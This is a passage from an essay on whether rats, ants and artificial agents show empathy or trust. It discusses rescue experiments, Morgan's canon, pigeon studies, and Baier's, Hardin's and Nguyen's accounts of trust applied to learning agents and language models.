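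Ants behave in a way that looks much the same. In 2009 Elise Nowbahari, Karen Hollis and colleagues tied a *Cataglyphis cursor* ant down with nylon thread and partly buried it in sand. Its nestmates dug around it, pulled at its limbs and bit the thread. They did not help an anaesthetised nestmate or an ant from another colony, so they may have been responding to a chemical signal from the victim. *O Sister, Where Art Thou?*, a review of rescue in ants, calls the rats' digging and biting "strikingly similar" to the ants' behaviour. Yet Nowbahari, Hollis and colleagues explained their result without mentioning shared emotion.

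Nowbahari, Hollis and two other researchers then compared the studies in *Pro-sociality without empathy* (Vasconcelos, Hollis and colleagues, 2012). They distinguish acting to benefit another from recognising and sharing another's feelings. They argue that evidence for empathy must show that the rescuer represents the victim's emotional state and aims to improve the victim's wellbeing. Researchers use two kinds of test to study goals in animals, and Vasconcelos and colleagues found that nobody had applied either to rescue.

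A goal devaluation test changes how much the outcome is worth. After a rat has learned to press a lever for food, the experimenter lets it eat its fill and then checks whether it presses less, before it can learn anything new about the lever. A rat that keeps pressing is acting from habit. A causal sensitivity test checks whether the animal responds to the effects of its action. If food arrives 80% of the time after a press and 10% of the time without one, the experimenter can raise the 10% to 80%. Pressing then makes no difference, and a rat that presses in order to get food should stop.

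In a rescue experiment, the experimenter could let the free rat discover that its cagemate has become comfortable in the container, perhaps because it now sleeps there. A rat concerned about its cagemate's distress should then lose interest in the door, while one that wants company should still open it. We would learn less if opening the door simply stopped releasing the cagemate, because both kinds of rat would have reason to give up.

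*Observation of rescue behaviour in wild boar (Sus scrofa)* cites a definition of rescue that requires the rescuer to put itself at risk and to get no immediate benefit, such as social contact. The rat experiment might not meet this definition, because the free rats ran no obvious risk and, in the main experiment, got a companion.

### Replies from later rat experiments

Rats don't free every rat in distress. Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues (2014), in *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience*, tested white rats with trapped rats of their own strain and of a black-and-white one:

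| Free rat's upbringing | Trapped rat | Free rats that learned to open the door |
|---|---|---|
| With its own strain | Cagemate of its own strain | 6 of 8 |
| With its own strain | Strangers of its own strain | 10 of 12 |
| With its own strain | Cagemate of the other strain | 5 of 7 |
| With its own strain | Strangers of the other strain | 4 of 16 |
| With its own strain, then two weeks with one rat of the other | Strangers of the other strain | 8 of 12 |
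| With the other strain from birth | Strangers of the other strain | 5 of 8 |
| With the other strain from birth | Strangers of its own strain | 1 of 8 |

An inborn response to relatives can't explain this pattern, and neither can a simple reflex to alarm calls, which were about as common with unfamiliar strains as with familiar ones. The pattern fits the idea that rats care about the kinds of rat they have lived with, but it fits a desire for company equally well, since rats that had never lived with the other strain showed little interest in its members and often fought them after release.

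Researchers still dispute whether rats open the door for company or to help. In *Animal empathy reconsidered*, Newen, Griem and colleagues (2026) cite Silberberg and colleagues, who attribute the door-opening to a desire for social contact, and Heslin and Brown, whose results suggest the same. Against this, they cite Cox and Reichel, whose rats helped whether or not they could interact with the other rat afterwards. The no-contact test from 2011 is weaker evidence than it looks, because its nine rats had first spent 12 days in sessions where opening the door brought contact. Still, they kept opening it for weeks without that reward, which leftover habit alone doesn't easily explain.

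Mice that appear to rescue others may be acting out of interest in the restraining device, according to *Rescue-like Behaviour in Mice*. The tests with empty and toy-filled containers make that explanation unlikely for rats.

A helper's own emotional state also appears to affect whether it helps. In 2016 Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues gave free rats midazolam, a drug that reduces anxiety. The treated rats failed to learn to free a trapped companion, although they still opened a container of chocolate, so the drug had not simply made them unable to work the door. This suggests that some arousal in the helper drives the helping. The experiment can't show whether the helper acts to relieve its own arousal or out of concern for the other rat.

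Newen and colleagues want to replace the yes-or-no question with a profile. They rate each species on how it registers another's emotional state, situation and thoughts, how flexibly it responds, and how well it coordinates socially. On their view, rats have a variety of empathy that falls short of the full human kind. The profile makes species easier to compare, but partly by setting the original question aside. It uses flexibility and coordination as proxies for an attitude of care, which the researchers consider mostly inaccessible without language, so a high rating on both would leave open whether the animal cares. Their illustration also overstates the priority rats give to helping. In it, a hungry rat frees its cagemate before going for the chocolate, whereas the real rats opened the two containers at similar speeds.

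### Does the simpler explanation win?

Both sides of such disputes appeal to simplicity. In *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (1894), C. Lloyd Morgan set out the rule now called Morgan's canon, which says that one should not explain an animal's action by a higher psychological faculty if a lower one can explain it. Morgan later added that the rule doesn't exclude higher faculties where there is independent evidence for them, and he warned that a simple explanation is not necessarily true.

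Following the canon sometimes leads to the right answer. While Jack was about to peck "THANK YOU", Jill would peck rapidly at the partition in his direction. This could be described as Jill trying to hurry him, but Epstein calls it more parsimonious to say that pigeons tend to peck at whatever reliably comes just before food. If pecking started to delay the food, a bird trying to speed things up should stop, while a bird with the simpler tendency should carry on. In a 1969 experiment by David and Harriet Williams, pigeons went on pecking a lit key even though each peck cancelled the food that would have followed. This makes the simpler explanation of Jill's behaviour more credible because it predicts the result, not because it uses fewer mental terms.

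In other cases the explanation that sounds more mental is the more economical one. Think of an agent in a shared kitchen that gets four kinds of evidence about its partner's speed and uses them in three decisions:

- The evidence is how long the partner takes over a job, how often it stands idle, whether the pot is full on time and how late the last soup was.
- The decisions are which job to give the partner, whether to wait for it and whether to fetch an ingredient itself.

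With four kinds of evidence and three decisions, an account with no partner model needs 12 links, one from each kind of evidence to each decision. If all the evidence feeds a single estimate of the partner's speed, and that estimate guides all the decisions, seven links are enough (4 + 3). With ten kinds of evidence and ten decisions, the first account needs 100 links and the second needs 20. The psychologist Andrew Whiten used this reasoning in 1996 to ask when an animal that reads behaviour should count as reading minds.

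The accounts also make different predictions. If there is one estimate, new evidence of any kind should change all three decisions at once, including in combinations that never came up in training. If there are twelve separate links, training could change one decision without changing the others. The agents that reassigned their partner's job after a swap of partners behaved as the single-estimate account predicts, but the researchers measured only some of the decisions that such an estimate might influence.

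A preference for simple mechanisms may also be misplaced in biology. As Epstein himself remarks, evolution has no criteria of parsimony, and animals are full of redundant mechanisms. The primatologist Frans de Waal used parsimony to argue against the canon: if two closely related species behave alike, the simpler assumption is that they do so for similar reasons. This supports attributing reasons like ours to chimpanzees and, to a lesser degree, rats, but not to a neural network trained from scratch, which shares no ancestor with us. However, researchers know exactly what reward the network received and can silence any unit in it, so they have less need of a rule of thumb like the canon.

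### Three accounts of trust

Trust seems to require more than an accurate estimate of how a partner will behave, and philosophers disagree about what else it requires. If an agent has learned to invest in a partner because the partner usually reciprocates, whether this counts as trust depends on the philosopher's account.

Annette Baier argues in "Trust and Antitrust" (1986) that trusting someone means relying on their goodwill, so the person who trusts can be betrayed as well as disappointed. Her example is Immanuel Kant, whose neighbours could tell the time by his walks. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they relied only on his habits.

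A simple learning trustor is in the neighbours' position. Suppose its estimate for investing is 2, its learning rate is 0.2 and the trustee keeps everything, leaving the trustor with a payoff of −2. The estimate falls to 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−2) = 1.2. It would also fall to 1.2 if a fault in the program had destroyed the money. People treat the two cases differently. Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser reported in 2004 that participants demanded better odds before taking a risk when another person rather than chance would decide the outcome. An agent could learn to respond more strongly to deliberate abuse than to accidents if abuse better predicted future losses. That would reproduce part of the human pattern, but Baier's betrayed truster also holds the other person answerable, and updating an estimate does not involve holding anyone answerable.

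Russell Hardin's account, in *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), is less demanding and does not require goodwill. I trust you if I expect you to take my interests into account because it is in your own interest to do so, typically because you want our relationship to continue. The trustees that learned to honour trust in repeated games do have such an interest. But the account also requires the trustor to expect them to honour trust for that reason, and a table of average payoffs does not represent reasons.

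Changing the trustee's incentives while leaving its record alone would test whether a trustor responds to those incentives or only to the record. In the version of the trust game where one abuse ends all future investment, a trustee should honour trust only if its discount factor is above 1/3. Suppose the discount factor of a trustee with a perfect record suddenly drops to 0.2, and the trustor can observe this. A trustor of Hardin's kind would withhold its next investment. A trustor that had learned only from the record would invest again and be cheated before it adjusted. Language models can be given a description of a partner's incentives, and some have explained their moves in repeated games by how long the game was likely to last, so they come closer to Hardin's account than simpler learners do. Their explanations may not describe the real causes of their moves, so the test would still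 be worth running on them.

In "Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude" (2022), C. Thi Nguyen argues that trust need not be directed at a person. On his account, to trust something is to rely on it and stop thinking about whether it is reliable. A climber trusts her rope when she stops asking whether it will hold and gives her attention to the climb.

An artificial trustor can question the trustee if we let it inspect the trustee before each investment, which reduces its payoff by 0.2. In the earlier trust game, an honoured investment earns 2 and a betrayed one loses 2, so investing without inspection earns 4p − 2 on average, where p is the probability that the trustee honours trust. Inspecting first and investing only if the trustee will honour it earns 2p − 0.2 on average. The trustor should therefore stop inspecting once p is above 0.9. In *When to (or Not to) Trust Intelligent Machines* (2021),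 Han, Perret and Powers similarly define trust as checking a partner less often after enough rounds of cooperation.

Yet an agent that calculates in each round whether inspection is worth 0.2 is still questioning its partner, though with little effort. Nguyen's account fits better if the agent has stopped doing the calculation and needs a large shock to start again. By that standard, a frozen policy that relies on its partner whatever happens looks like the most trusting agent, which is awkward because it fails the condition that trust-like behaviour should respond to evidence. It may be more accurate to say that such a policy can't question its partner than that it has stopped doing so.

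### If a state does the work of trust

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Daniel Dennett distinguishes three ways to predict what a system will do. One can calculate from its physics, assume that it works as designed, or take the intentional stance, which means treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want, and predicting that it will act accordingly. Dennett holds that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in rich detail really does have beliefs and desires, because having them is just being predictable in this way.

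The description "it trusts this partner" captures a real pattern. Suppose that a table of estimates, a recurrent network and a language model all rely on partners with good records, check them less over time and become wary after a partner exploits them. A list of one network's parameters would predict that network's moves, but it would not show what the three agents have in common, and it would be useless for predicting the next network trained. Dennett's opponents can't dismiss the description as a convenient fiction unless they explain why it predicts so well.

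How much the stance adds depends on the agent. The Q-learning trustor from the trust experiments invests only if its partner reciprocated last time. That rule predicts everything the trustor does, so calling it trusting adds nothing, just as it adds nothing to say that a thermostat believes the room is cold. A language model, however, may have to respond to a partner's excuse, a rumour from a third party and a change in the stakes. Nobody has a short rule that predicts its response, and treating the model as an agent with expectations is often the only practical way to do so.

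Ned Block pointed out in 1981 that a machine could in principle hold an intelligent conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Its behaviour would be right but there would be no intelligence behind it. Functionalism avoids this problem by looking inside. For a functionalist, a mental state is whatever plays a certain role, defined by what causes it, what it causes and how it interacts with other states. What it is made of doesn't matter. A state that plays the role of trust would have to

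- grow stronger with evidence that a particular partner is reliable
- make the agent readier to rely on that partner in several kinds of decision
- reduce how much the agent checks the partner
- weaken after a breach, and more after a deliberate breach than after an accident.

If one state inside an agent did all this, it would be hard to say why calling it trust would be a mistake. The fact that reward produced the state explains where it came from, but is compatible with any view of what it is now. People also learn whom to trust from how others have treated them. Epstein and colleagues say that one could give a reinforcement account of comparable human language too. If they are right, a history of rewards doesn't stop an exchange from being a conversation, unless we accept that people have never had conversations either.

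The role also rules out some candidates. The "trust" value in Emergent Trust Learning isn't tied to a particular partner, so it fails the first requirement despite its name. The "hold" units in the nose-poke agents track where a partner is, but there is no sign that they track how reliable it has been. No experiment described so far has found a single state that meets all four requirements.

Behaviourists also worry that mental terms only rename what they should explain. Epstein (1986), in *Simulation Research in the Analysis of Behavior*, asks whether it helps to say that a two-year-old recognises her reflection because she has developed a "self-concept". Likewise, saying that an agent relied on its partner because it trusted that partner explains nothing if trusting just means relying. Functionalists answer by treating the claim as a hypothesis that one internal state has many effects.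 Researchers could look for that state and suppress it. If the agent then relied less on its partner, checked more and no longer distinguished old partners from strangers, "trust" would name a cause. If each effect had a separate mechanism, the word would at best be shorthand.

The functionalist reply succeeds for trust in Hardin's sense, and probably in Nguyen's, if the agent has the right internal organisation. It is less convincing for trust in Baier's sense. Someone might build an agent that demanded an explanation from a partner that had let it down, but whether the demand expressed resentment or only improved the partner's future behaviour would depend partly on whether the agent felt anything.

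### Why felt empathy is harder to reach

Much of trust is a disposition to act. A woman trusts her husband while she is asleep, and she may trust her bank for years without feeling anything about it. Showing that a state functions as trust therefore shows most of what the word means on Hardin's and Nguyen's accounts. Affective empathy is different because the feeling is part of the definition. Newen and colleagues give the example of an anaesthetist who sees from a patient's face that he is frightened, calms him and starts the treatment without feeling any fear herself. She responds as an empathetic person would, at least as the patient experiences it, but she lacks affective empathy.

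A functionalist about feelings as well as trust will answer that an agent with a state that plays the role of shared distress would really be distressed. This may be true, but it is much more controversial than functionalism about trust, and nobody can yet describe the role in enough detail to check whether an agent has such a state. The helping tests in the earlier table measure how much a partner's welfare counts in an agent's choices, so they can't supply that detail. Brain research doesn't settle the matter either, since Newen and colleagues find no single neural correlate of empathy in humans and doubt that a clear one would carry over to species with very different brains.

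Independent evidence suggests that rats may feel something when they see a trapped cagemate, even if their reason for opening the door is still in doubt. They are mammals that share some brain circuits with people, and a drug that calms people also stops rats from helping. The case for feeling in an artificial agent can't start from shared biology. If the agent is a language model, its fluent talk of sympathy is also weak evidence, because it learned from people who wrote about their own sympathy.

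One might hope to ask the agent about its attitude. *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, a paper on pain in fish, points out that people's reports of their feelings are also learned, arbitrary responses that convey an internal state to an observer. It suggests testing whether animals can use their internal states as cues in a similar way. Lubinski and Thompson (1987), in *An Animal Model of the Interpersonal Communication of Interoceptive (Private) States*, showed that pigeons can. They taught pigeons to communicate with each other based on how cocaine, the sedative pentobarbital or saline affected one of them. The birds' performance carried over to two drugs not used in training, and they kept it up when they were neither hungry nor rewarded with food.

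These pigeons had access to a difference inside themselves that no observer could see. Jill did not need such access to name a colour. Training could give an artificial agent the same ability, for instance by rewarding it for sending one symbol when its own value estimate drops and another when its partner's does. Its reports might be fully accurate, but the reward would depend only on whether the symbol matched the estimate that dropped, so the agent would learn to send the same symbols whether or not a falling estimate felt like anything.
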